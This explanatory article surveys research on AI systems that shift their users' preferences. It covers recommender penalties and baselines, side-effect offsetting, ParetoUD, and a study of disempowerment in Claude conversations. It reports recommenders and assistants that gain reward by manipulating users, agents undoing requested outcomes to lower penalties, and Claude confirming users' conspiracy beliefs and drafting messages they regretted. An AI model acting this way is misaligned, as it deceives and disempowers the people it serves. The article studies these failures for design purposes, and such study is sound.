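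The closest evidence from real users is a large randomised field experiment reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). A platform ran a temporary content moderation campaign for a social purpose. The campaign changed users' behaviour, and the recommender learned from the new behaviour and changed how it allocated the feed. Engagement rose and stayed higher after the campaign ended. The experiment measured behaviour rather than preferences, but it supports the demand for long-term measurement, because checking the results only during the campaign would have missed the lasting effect.

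### How large the penalty has to be

In the example of the news recommender with three plans, a penalty makes Neutral win only if it outweighs what each other plan gains over Neutral. Neutral has no influence and scores 8, so for every other plan *a*,

    λ > ( S(a) − 8 ) / I(a)

The right-hand side is the score that the plan gains for each unit of influence.

| Plan | Penalty needed on the ordinary score | Penalty needed on the indifferent score |
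|---|---|---|
| Vivid | (9 − 8) / 3 = 1/3 | (9 − 8) / 3 = 1/3 |
| Steer | (11 − 8) / 6 = **1/2** | None, since 6 is below 8 |

With the ordinary score, the recommender chooses Neutral only if λ exceeds 1/2. With the indifferent score, which removes the incentive to change the user's opinions, λ only needs to exceed 1/3. At λ = 0.4, Steer still beats Neutral on the ordinary score, by 8.6 to 8, and the user's opinions move by the full 6 units. When the same penalty is applied to the indifferent score, the recommender chooses Neutral and the user's opinions don't move.

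The difference grows with the gain from manipulation. If Steer gained 20 points from changing the user's opinions instead of 5, its ordinary score would be 26, and λ would have to exceed 3. A penalty that heavy would also rule out plans that most people would want. Suppose the recommender could introduce the reader to an excellent local newspaper, with a direct value of 10 and an influence of 1. At λ = 3, this plan scores 7, which is less than Neutral. On the indifferent score, λ can stay just above 1/3, where the newspaper plan scores about 9.7 and is chosen.

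The two measures therefore work well together. Indifference handles influence that would raise the recommender's score, however large the gain, and a modest penalty handles the remaining influence. Carroll and colleagues' objective keeps actual engagement as one of its three terms, so their recommender can still gain by making users easier to please. A designer could replace that term with a path-specific score and keep the other two.

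Someone still has to choose the penalty's weight. Carroll and colleagues avoid one difficulty by measuring shifts in the same unit as engagement, but nothing in their method shows that equal weights are correct. Research on *side effects*, the unnecessary damage an agent does while carrying out a task, suggests a rule of thumb. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses the largest weight that still lets the agent complete its task, and for its approximate method allows a loss of up to 10% of the task reward. Carroll and colleagues' equal weights would fail that test if the task were to maximise engagement.

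Competition may also push companies to choose a small weight. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Alex Turner, who designed a side-effect penalty called attainable utility preservation, compares the weight to a knob that sets how much impact an AI system may have. He expects competing firms to keep turning the knob to allow a little more impact.

### Penalising people for changing by themselves

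Suppose the reader whose neighbour gets them interested in local politics would drift by 2 units over the month without the recommender's influence. The recommender can allow this drift by following Neutral, or it can follow a plan called *Hold*, which keeps local politics out of the feed and distracts the reader with other topics. Hold has a slightly lower direct value, but the reader ends the month with the same opinions they started with.

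| Plan | Direct value | Reader's final position | Score if the baseline is the start | Score if the baseline is the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 | 2 | 7 | **8** |
| Hold | 7.5 | 0 | **7.5** | 6.5 |

Here the penalty weight λ is 0.5. If the penalty measures distance from the reader's starting point, the recommender chooses Hold for any λ above 1/4, including the smallest weights that keep it from choosing Vivid. If the penalty measures distance from where the reader would have gone anyway, it falls on Hold.

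The first penalty applies to any change in the reader, and the second only to the recommender's contribution to that change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, examined this choice in small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. When they penalised the agent for options it lost compared with the starting state, it took the sushi away, because the person eating it would have counted as a loss. The agent left the sushi on the belt when they instead compared the world with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

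They call this behaviour *interference*. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say an interference incentive exists if some policy scores better than the baseline policy of leaving things alone when the task reward is set to zero, so that only the side-effects term remains. For the reader above, when the baseline is the starting point, leaving things alone incurs a penalty of 2λ and Hold incurs none, so the incentive exists. When the baseline is the forecast, leaving things alone incurs no penalty and no policy can do better.

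A forecast that is right on average can still lead a recommender to interfere. Suppose half of all readers would drift by 4 units and half would not drift at all, and the designer can't tell them apart, so the forecast for everyone is 2. Under Neutral, every reader ends up 2 units from the forecast, and the recommender is penalised. It could avoid the penalty by nudging everyone to exactly 2. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem with a visitor who has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. They would like to compare the agent's effects with what this particular visitor was going to do, but they don't know how to do that outside a simulation.

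Carey suggested comparing whole distributions of preferences. This would remove the reward for making people average, because the baseline predicts half the readers at 4 and half at 0. But it would not detect a recommender that stopped the readers who were about to change from changing and changed the others in their place.

The forecast also doesn't show whether the default is good. Krakovna and colleagues use the baseline only to decide what the agent is responsible for, and accept that the default may have bad outcomes. Carroll and colleagues call the same kind of baseline safe. But if a random feed would frighten its readers, a recommender that frightens them equally adds no harm beyond the default, and the result still isn't safe.

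### Undoing what the user asked for

Penalising the agent's own contribution creates a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. In another of their simulated worlds, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as the agent's doing and kept lowering its score. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, gives the example of an AI system that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

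A recommender could do something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose a listener asks a music service to help them get into jazz, and the service earns 5 points when they finish an introductory course. The listener would not have come to like jazz without the service, so it loses 0.5 points for each day the new taste lasts. If the taste lasts 30 days, the service scores 5 − 15 = −10, whereas it scores 0 if it refuses to help. It scores highest, at 4.5, if it teaches the listener to like jazz and then bores them with it after a day.

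Counting each change only once would prevent this. A *stepwise* baseline compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The service is then penalised for the new taste only on the day it appears, so it gains nothing by reversing it. In the vase world, every penalty with this baseline worked as intended.

But some offsetting is desirable. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With a stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. By the same logic, a news recommender that had sent a frightening story on Monday would have no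 reason to send the crime figures on Tuesday, even if they would calm the reader. Turner adds that some versions of the penalty would penalise the agent again for closing the door, because doing so changes the new default.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend measuring from the start and using the task reward to specify which effects belong to the task. The music service should earn a point for each day the listener enjoys jazz, instead of 5 points for the course. A lasting taste then earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 a day, so the service gains by leaving the taste alone. This works when the designer knows which changes the user asked for. Filan mentions two general ways to decide which effects to penalise: exempting the effects of other people's actions, or separating an agent's goals from its means. Turner expects both to become messy and open to exploitation in unusual cases.

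### Other people's choices

An agent is *clingy* if it stops both itself and other people from having the effects that the penalty counts. Measuring effects from a forecast does not fully prevent this, because people react to what the agent does. Suppose a recommender shows someone an article, they discuss it with a neighbour, and the neighbour persuades them to join a campaign. Without the article, the conversation would not have happened. If the penalty counts everything that followed, the recommender has a reason to avoid any article that might start a conversation.

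Holding an agent responsible for everything that follows from its actions encourages it to limit what people do. The designer could exempt the effects of other people's free decisions, but that would encourage the agent to work through those people. For example, the recommender could show the neighbour a petition and let the neighbour do the persuading without being penalised.

The problem is especially awkward for preferences because a person's own thinking contributes to a change of mind after reading a post. A reader may consider an argument for a week and then accept it. Whether to attribute that change to the recommender or the reader is partly a judgement about acceptable influence, and comparing two forecasts can't settle it. Turner thinks his penalty does little against manipulation, except where an agent would manipulate people to gain power.

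### Welcome and unwelcome shifts

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that causal comparisons ignore what matters most, which is whether people welcome a change in their preferences. Their targets include the frozen preference model, the path-specific objective, and Carroll and colleagues' natural shifts. People welcome some changes even when a recommender causes them. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. He would benefit from a service that gradually changed his taste, but a penalty would treat that change the same way as one he hated.

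They argue that only *meta-preferences*, people's preferences about their own preferences, can separate the two. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and wish they liked it. People also care how their preferences change, and may accept a change that comes from study or experience but not one that comes from hidden pressure. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell users how an item is likely to change them and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let them reject the inference.

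The objection is stronger against a penalty than against indifference. An indifferent recommender would not be penalised for giving someone a taste for mushrooms, though it would have no reason to encourage one. Carroll and colleagues say that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders. If the penalty has a finite weight, the recommender will still cause a shift that is valuable enough to outweigh it.

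Meta-preferences are also hard to learn. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that the behaviour recommenders learn from is poor evidence of which desires users endorse. He reproduces a simplified scoring formula in which a predicted like counts 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, so a guilty pleasure can score the same as a wholehearted one. A platform would therefore have to ask users which desires they endorse, but asking can change what they want. Brown imagines a lawyer who realises that she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. The question helped to create her new desire, which may well be an improvement.

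Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender that obeys meta-preferences could try to change those instead, and then shift the ordinary preferences with the user's approval. They don't know how easy this would be, but they cite work suggesting that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, which can change from moment to moment. If meta-preferences also resist influence that isn't aimed at them, removing the incentive to change them might be enough to protect them, so they would suit an indifferent objective better than tastes in music or news do.

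In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) combine the two approaches in a theoretical framework that they have not tested on users. One condition, *reflective endorsement*, limits how much people may regret the whole course of events when they judge it by their final preferences. A recommender that had talked its users into being grateful would satisfy this condition, so Kanwal and Tran also limit how far a system may move people compared with a baseline policy.

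A penalty could use meta-preferences in a similar way. Suppose a listener says they would like to move 2 units towards classical music. If the designer made that point the new baseline, the recommender would be penalised whenever the listener fell short of it, and would gain by pushing them on after they had lost interest. Exempting any shift of up to 2 units in that direction would be safer, because the recommender could then help the listener move without being penalised but would have no incentive to push them.

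## An assistant forbidden to change what its user wants

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares the strictest constraint on influence, a complete ban, with seven other objectives for an assistant whose user's wants may change. Carroll and two co-authors, Dragan and Russell, had also worked on the penalised recommender.

Their first example is Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction may do best by soothing her worries about her health. Alice would then be truly satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she made the first request. The designer has to decide whether the objective should serve her earlier preferences or her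 later ones.

### A person whose reward function can change

In the usual model of an AI assistant, the person has one fixed reward function, which assigns a value to everything the assistant might do. Carroll and colleagues let this function depend on the person's *cognitive state*, written θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects the person's judgement. The assistant's actions can change θ. The same action can then have one value today and another next month, and the model doesn't determine which value counts.

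They define influence by comparison with an assistant that does nothing. A policy π influences the person if

    P( θ₀, θ₁, … | π ) ≠ P( θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop )

Here π_noop is the policy of doing nothing at every step, and each side gives the probability of every course the person's cognitive state could take. Any departure from what would have happened without the assistant counts as influence, however small and whatever its cause. In their sense, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person.

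This definition is closer to Carey's impact incentive than to an instrumental control incentive, because it includes side effects. Even an objective that rewards an agent only for acting at random would create an incentive for influence if random actions changed people. Carroll and colleagues chose the broad definition because many real settings, like the users in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, don't seem stable enough for side effects to be harmless.

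### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one if he already is. If the assistant does nothing, he returns to his ordinary self.

| Action | Value to ordinary Bob | Value to Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

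*Real-time reward* scores each action by what Bob wants at the time and adds up the scores. Over five steps, doing nothing scores 50. Showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the next four, for a total of 300, so the assistant converts him. Over two steps, showing him the theories would score 0, against 20 for doing nothing, so converting him scores higher only over three or more steps.

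*Initial reward* scores every step using Bob's preferences at the start. Under this objective, five rounds of conspiracy theories score −500, so the assistant leaves him alone. This looks like a solution because changes in Bob's preferences don't affect how steps are scored.

But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences. Showing him more conspiracy material then scores 100 at every step. If he later returns to his ordinary self by chance and no longer wants the material, the assistant still shows it and draws him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because while he is locked in, he will keep saying he wants more.

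The assistant's score rewards showing Bob the material, not his return to his old opinions. But the material changes his mind, so in this case an indifferent objective causes incidental influence at every relapse.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a related effect in a simulation in which social norms change suddenly. An AI system aligned at a fixed strength to a user's earlier values kept the user from moving away from them after the norms changed. Weakening the alignment while the user was still adjusting let the user move away from those values. Combining this with faster learning by the system reduced the losses that followed the change.

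*Natural-shifts reward* judges each step by the preferences Bob would have had by then if the assistant had done nothing. If he starts as his ordinary self, the assistant leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, he would recover after one step without the assistant, so only the first step is judged by the conspiracy theorist's values. The assistant shows him one more round and then stops. However, if it replans at every step, forecasting from Bob's current state, it treats each step as the first and never stops.

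Carroll and colleagues call this ban *constrained real-time reward*. The assistant maximises real-time reward, but only among policies under which Bob's cognitive state changes exactly as it would have without the assistant's influence. The assistant ends up doing nothing, and if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, he recovers.

### Derek, who wants to be a poet

Carroll and colleagues adapted their example of Derek from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to, but if he became a poet he would hate it, and each step of that life would be worth −10 to him.

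Under real-time reward, the assistant leaves Derek alone, because his unhappiness as a poet would lower its score. Under initial reward, it encourages him and keeps encouraging him however miserable he gets, because the reward uses the preferences he had at the start, when he admired poets. Natural-shifts reward has the same result, because it scores each step by the preferences Derek would have had without the assistant, and he would have kept his ambition.

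Neither objective rewards the assistant for making Derek dislike poetry. The score rewards it when Derek writes poetry, and writing it makes him dislike it. Carroll and colleagues group the path-specific objective with natural-shifts reward, so on their reading it has this weakness too. They count the outcome as undesirable, but they say such labels are their own moral judgements. Someone who thinks a great ambition is worth some unhappiness could disagree.

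Here are all eight objectives, for a Bob who starts as his ordinary self and has at least three steps ahead of him.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Convert | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Convert | Encourage, then stop at the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone | Encourage |
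| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the assistant | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with influence forbidden | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, counting only the present step | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
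| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Final reward gives the assistant the most freedom to influence people, because only the last version of the person has to approve. Under this objective, the assistant gets Derek to write poetry until the last step and then lets him stop, so that he looks back on the poems as someone who admires poets again.

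Myopic reward doesn't remove influence either. A recommender rewarded only for the next click will serve clickbait, even though clickbait makes users lose trust in its recommendations. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid this. But a longer horizon also gives slower kinds of influence time to increase the reward, as Bob's conversion does from the third step.

An assistant that maximizes real-time reward can influence a person in ways that no version of that person wants. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, one version values inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the other values them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction, but the assistant influences the person at every step except the last, because the second version scores both options higher than the first version scores either. Adding up the scores of different versions makes sense only if they use the same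 scale, and it is unclear how anyone could check this.

Constrained real-time reward and unambiguous desirability are the only objectives that leave both Bob and Derek alone without a designer having to choose a version of each person, and they do so by having the assistant do nothing.

### The same numbers with the opposite moral

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which she doesn't want. Once she has energy, she is glad of the nudges and wants the trainer to keep giving them even when she is tired.

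Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same numbers as Bob. Tired Diana values a nudge at −100 and energised Diana values it at 100, so every objective either converts Bob and nudges Diana or protects Bob and leaves Diana on the couch. Many people would want the assistant to treat the two differently. No formula that uses only these numbers can do that, so the designer has to supply something else, such as a judgement about which version of a person has authority.

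The examples use invented numbers and are not based on experiments with real people. They prove that each objective can go wrong or become useless in some situation, but they don't show how often this would happen. The model also assumes that the designer knows every version of the person and what would turn one into another. Carroll and colleagues point out that the moral difficulty remains even when the designer knows all this.

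### What the ban rules out

In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under the ban. The examples offer few actions, which makes this outcome more likely. A real assistant could book a train or fix a spreadsheet without changing what its user wants. But the ban allows no influence at all, so even the news editor's gentler version of the dramatic stories, which moved the reader by one unit, would break it.

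The ban is even broader if θ includes the user's beliefs, because an assistant that corrects a false rumour has then influenced its user. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief should generally not count as a change in the reward function, but they doubt that anyone can cleanly separate beliefs from preferences when learning both from behaviour.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. Their objection to persuasion is much narrower than a ban on every change an assistant causes.

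The ban also requires a definition of doing nothing. For a recommender this might mean a default feed, and for a chat assistant it might mean a refusal, a bare answer or no reply. Each choice would lead users to different preferences later. Carroll and colleagues accept that the definition is hard to settle in practice, and advise more caution about influence where it is hardest to settle.

### Influence that every version prefers

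Carroll and colleagues' own alternative permits some influence. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every version that the person could become values it at least as highly as inaction:

    EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop)     for every reachable θ

EU_θ is the expected total value as version θ would judge it. Among the policies that pass, the assistant picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning no other passing policy is better for one version and at least as good for all the rest. The full objective is called ParetoUD. It doesn't compare one version's scores with another's, so it avoids the problem of different scales.

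Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An assistant could persuade Taylor to do either, or leave Taylor undecided. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but in either case would still agree with the undecided Taylor that staying undecided is the worst outcome. A ban on changing what Taylor wants would lead to that outcome. ParetoUD lets the assistant persuade Taylor, but doesn't settle which career to recommend.

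ParetoUD selects inaction for Bob, Derek and Diana because one version of each person objects to the assistant's help, and one objection is enough. Versions that may never exist can also veto, because a version counts as reachable if any policy could produce it. Suppose a very persuasive assistant could turn Diana into someone who despises exercise. That hypothetical Diana could then block a fitness plan that the real Diana would welcome. The more ways an assistant has to change people, the more versions have to agree, so the rule may become stricter as the assistant becomes more capable.

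Inaction always passes the test, because the test only requires an option to be no worse than inaction. Kanwal and Tran argue that ParetoUD would therefore often recommend inaction in real situations. Carroll and colleagues call this conservatism its main drawback, and suggest that if only inaction passes, the designer should ask whether to build the system at all.

ParetoUD can also allow influence that makes the user feel worse. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and values his situation at −1. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of him prefers two units to one, so ParetoUD allows the policy. But he now worries and still misses his target, so he values his new situation at −5. ParetoUD doesn't detect this harm because the worry doesn't change how any one version of him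 ranks the options. An assistant maximizing real-time reward would not have made him anxious.

### When a penalty can replace a limit

A limit above zero is less strict than a ban. For the news recommender, a limit of 3 units on the ordinary score allows Neutral and Vivid but excludes Steer, so the recommender selects Vivid. One might expect some penalty weight λ to give the same result.

| Plan | Ordinary score | Influence | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 |
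|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 | 0 | 8 | **8** | **8** |
| Vivid | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Steer | 11 | 6 | **8.6** | **8** | 7.4 |

The recommender never chooses Vivid, whatever the weight λ. Vivid beats Neutral only if λ is below 1/3, and it beats Steer only if λ is above 2/3. As λ rises, the recommender switches from the most manipulative plan to the blandest. If Vivid scored 10 instead, the recommender would choose it for any λ between 1/3 and 2/3.

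The two cases differ in whether extra influence brings diminishing returns. With Vivid at 10, the first 3 units of influence gain 2 points and the next 3 gain 1. With Vivid at 9, the first 3 gain 1 and the next 3 gain 2. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows that, under mild conditions, a suitable weight exists in *convex* problems, where returns diminish throughout. Deep learning problems are rarely convex, and checking whether the trade-off has the right shape near the limit would require solving the constrained problem first.

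A limit on *average* influence, by contrast, protects people poorly. A recommender could give half its readers Steer and the other half Neutral. Average influence would be 3, as the limit requires, and the average score would be 9.5, which is higher than Vivid's. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain what a penalty can do in this case. The right weight, here 0.5, gives the correct best score, since 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 9.5, but it doesn't identify the mixture that achieves that score within the limit. At that weight Neutral and Steer tie, so every mixture of the two is equally good under the penalty, including Steer for everybody.

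Their example is a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible at its base. If the regions have low weights, the robot neglects them. If one region has a high weight, the robot never leaves it. If both regions and the base have exactly equal weights, any behaviour is optimal. Their remedy is to keep adjusting the weights while the robot is running, so that it alternates between places and meets its targets over time. A news recommender built this way would alternate between Steer and Neutral, so a limit meant to protect each reader has to apply to each reader and to each period that matters.

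Even when a suitable weight exists, it can be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 weights across six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. They then used a method that raises the weight during training while the requirement is unmet and lowers it when the requirement is exceeded. This method hit the target with 15 of 20 settings and reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

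They also argue that a limit makes it easier to hold a company accountable. Raising a limit from 2 units to 3 visibly relaxes the rule, while lowering λ can look like routine tuning. But they recommend penalties for soft preferences and for proxies that have no clear threshold. A listener's taste in music is one such case, since nobody could defend a limit of 2 units over one of 3. A rule that a chatbot must never talk a patient out of treatment works better as a constraint.

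### When the measurement is wrong

Penalizing influence and limiting it both require a measure of influence and a baseline. A penalty also needs a weight for trading influence off against the score, while a limit needs a level of influence that is acceptable in its own right. Errors affect the two methods differently.

Suppose an error in the forecast of readers' opinions adds 2.5 units to the measured influence of every plan. A penalty subtracts the same extra amount from each plan's score, so the ranking doesn't change, but a limit of 2 excludes all three plans, including the harmless one. With the adjustable weights that Ramirez and colleagues describe, a weight that never stops growing often means that no policy can meet the requirement, which would at least warn the designer.

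If the measure instead detects only half of the real influence, both the penalty and the constraint can fail. Vivid's 3 units are measured as 1.5, which is within a limit of 2. With λ = 0.5 and the indifferent score, Vivid gets 9 − 0.75 = 8.25 and beats Neutral. A designer who knew about the error could correct the penalty by doubling λ and the constraint by halving the limit. Neither change would help with a kind of influence that the measure misses completely.

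An exact ban is the most sensitive to error because the designer has to establish that two probability distributions are identical. This is impossible with a finite sample of users, so the designer has to allow some difference between the distributions. A limit that holds for users in training may also fail for new ones. Ramirez and colleagues add that penalties have the same weakness.

### Tutoring and therapy

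The purpose of some services is to change the user. A tutor has failed if a pupil's beliefs and interests are the same as they would have been without the tutoring, and so has a therapist whose client never thinks differently. Carroll and colleagues mention tutoring and therapy as reasons not to avoid all influence.

Ignoring the change doesn't work well here either. Their example is Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought. If a company trains the chatbot on his preferences at that point, the chatbot may encourage those patterns even if he would have come to question them on his own. The ban would prevent this, but it would also prevent the chatbot from helping Charlie question those patterns sooner.

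Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, propose to govern such changes instead of preventing them. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and they limit it with several constraints at once. Besides reflective endorsement, which limits regret at the end, they include:

- *Inner coherence*, which limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
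- *Bounded influence*, which limits how far preferences move from a baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity*, under which the system must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*, which favours keeping a person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

Together, these constraints could separate the cases on which the single objectives failed. Derek would regret his life as a poet, so reflective endorsement rules it out. Bob, once converted, would approve of his conversion, but epistemic integrity forbids it if the theories are false. Diana, once energised, approves of the nudges, and an honest nudge gives her no false beliefs, so the trainer may act if the nudge stays within the limit on influence. Bob's and Diana's cases differ in whether the person's new beliefs are true, which the constraints take into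 account and the reward numbers do not.

Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education, the baseline for bounded influence could be a human tutor instead of inaction. Suppose a pupil's interest in mathematics would grow by 1 unit without help and by 5 with a good human tutor, and the limit is 2 units from the baseline. If the baseline is inaction, an AI tutor may increase the pupil's interest by at most 3 units. If the baseline is the human tutor, the increase must be between 3 and 7 units, so the AI has to influence the pupil and would break the rule by doing nothing.

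Their formula for bounded influence has some gaps:

    Δ(t) = distance between the expected preferences at time t under π and under π₀
    Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … ≤ B,     and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

π₀ is the baseline policy, B is a total budget and δ is a cap. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but it actually limits the distance from the baseline, so a sudden jump of size δ is allowed and a slow change beyond δ is not. The budget counts a lasting change again at every step. If a pupil gains 1 unit of interest and keeps it for 30 days, the tutor uses up 30 units, and with a budget of 15 it would have to undo its work halfway through, much like the music service that bores its listener with jazz. And because the formula compares *expected* preferences, a system that was equally likely to push a person far in either direction would register no influence at all. Carroll and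 colleagues' ban, which compares whole distributions, would catch this.

A designer could repair these faults in a first sketch, for instance by limiting the change between steps. Measurement is harder, because the system can't observe preferences or beliefs directly, and Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure distance, regret and factual error. They suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so that a tool with small, passing effects would face much lighter requirements than a companion that someone talks to every day.

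They also accept that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when a person's present course is harmful, as in addiction. If a chatbot for gamblers may not move them far from where they would have gone alone, it can do little about their addiction. A baseline that includes treatment would let the chatbot help, but someone would first have to decide that the wish to gamble is the one that should change.

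## A chat assistant trained on a score that barely weighs users' independence

Companies commonly train chat assistants with a *preference model*, which has learned from people's choices between replies to score new ones. At least one of these models behaves almost as if it were indifferent to influence, though nobody designed them to be. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested that model in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), after studying how people use Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

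### Disempowerment and influence

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

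Transcripts rarely show what a person really values, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation could have such an effect. They rated it as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant validates questionable beliefs | The assistant confirms delusions or invents information |
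| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks the assistant what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
| Action distortion | The user regularly hands over significant single decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

Ratings of disempowerment potential don't measure influence. An assistant that corrects a false rumour influences its user without disempowering them. Confirming a delusion has disempowerment potential even if the user would have kept believing it anyway. The misleading public comment changes neither the person's preferences nor their beliefs. The ratings also include no baseline for what a user would have thought or done without the assistant.

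### Rare overall, more common in personal matters

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One language model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. On a test set, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe kinds, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The rate of moderate or severe cases depended heavily on the topic. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for healthcare and wellness, about 5% for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

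Claude distorted users' view of reality far more often by agreeing with what they already suspected than by making things up. For instance, it agreed that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them. Users usually sought this agreement and built on it, and most of these conversations became more distorted as they went on.

Some transcripts contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because users who regret something may never come back to say so.

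### What users rated highly

Sharma and colleagues also examined 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% of all ratings were a thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and this held for every kind of potential.

When the harm had visibly happened, ratings varied with the type of harm. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't their own, since the signs of these harms often include regret.

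An assistant trained directly on these thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might therefore learn to disempower people, as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment did with simulated users. But the ratings don't show what users were rewarding, because each one covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply.

In this rated sample, disempowerment potential also became more common during 2025, even within individual topics. The cause is unclear, partly because the people who leave ratings may have changed.

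### Choosing the best of N replies

Researchers can use *best-of-N selection* to find out what a preference model rewards. An assistant writes N replies to the same message, the preference model scores them, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the preference model rewards, without training the assistant further.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of an assistant's replies to a message are disempowering. The chance that the selected reply is disempowering then depends on N and on what the score rewards.

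| Replies compared (N) | Score unrelated to disempowerment | Score that always avoids it | Score that always selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 9% | 51% |
| 4 | 30% | 0.8% | 76% |
| 8 | 30% | under 0.01% | 94% |

If p is the share of disempowering replies and N is the number of replies the researchers compare, the last two columns are pᴺ and 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The first column stays at p for every N.

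To get messages that invite disempowering replies, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 candidate conversations, each ending with a user who wanted the assistant to confirm a claim, make a judgement or take a decision. A smaller model, instructed to validate users and give them orders, answered each candidate ten times. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that drew the most disempowering answers.

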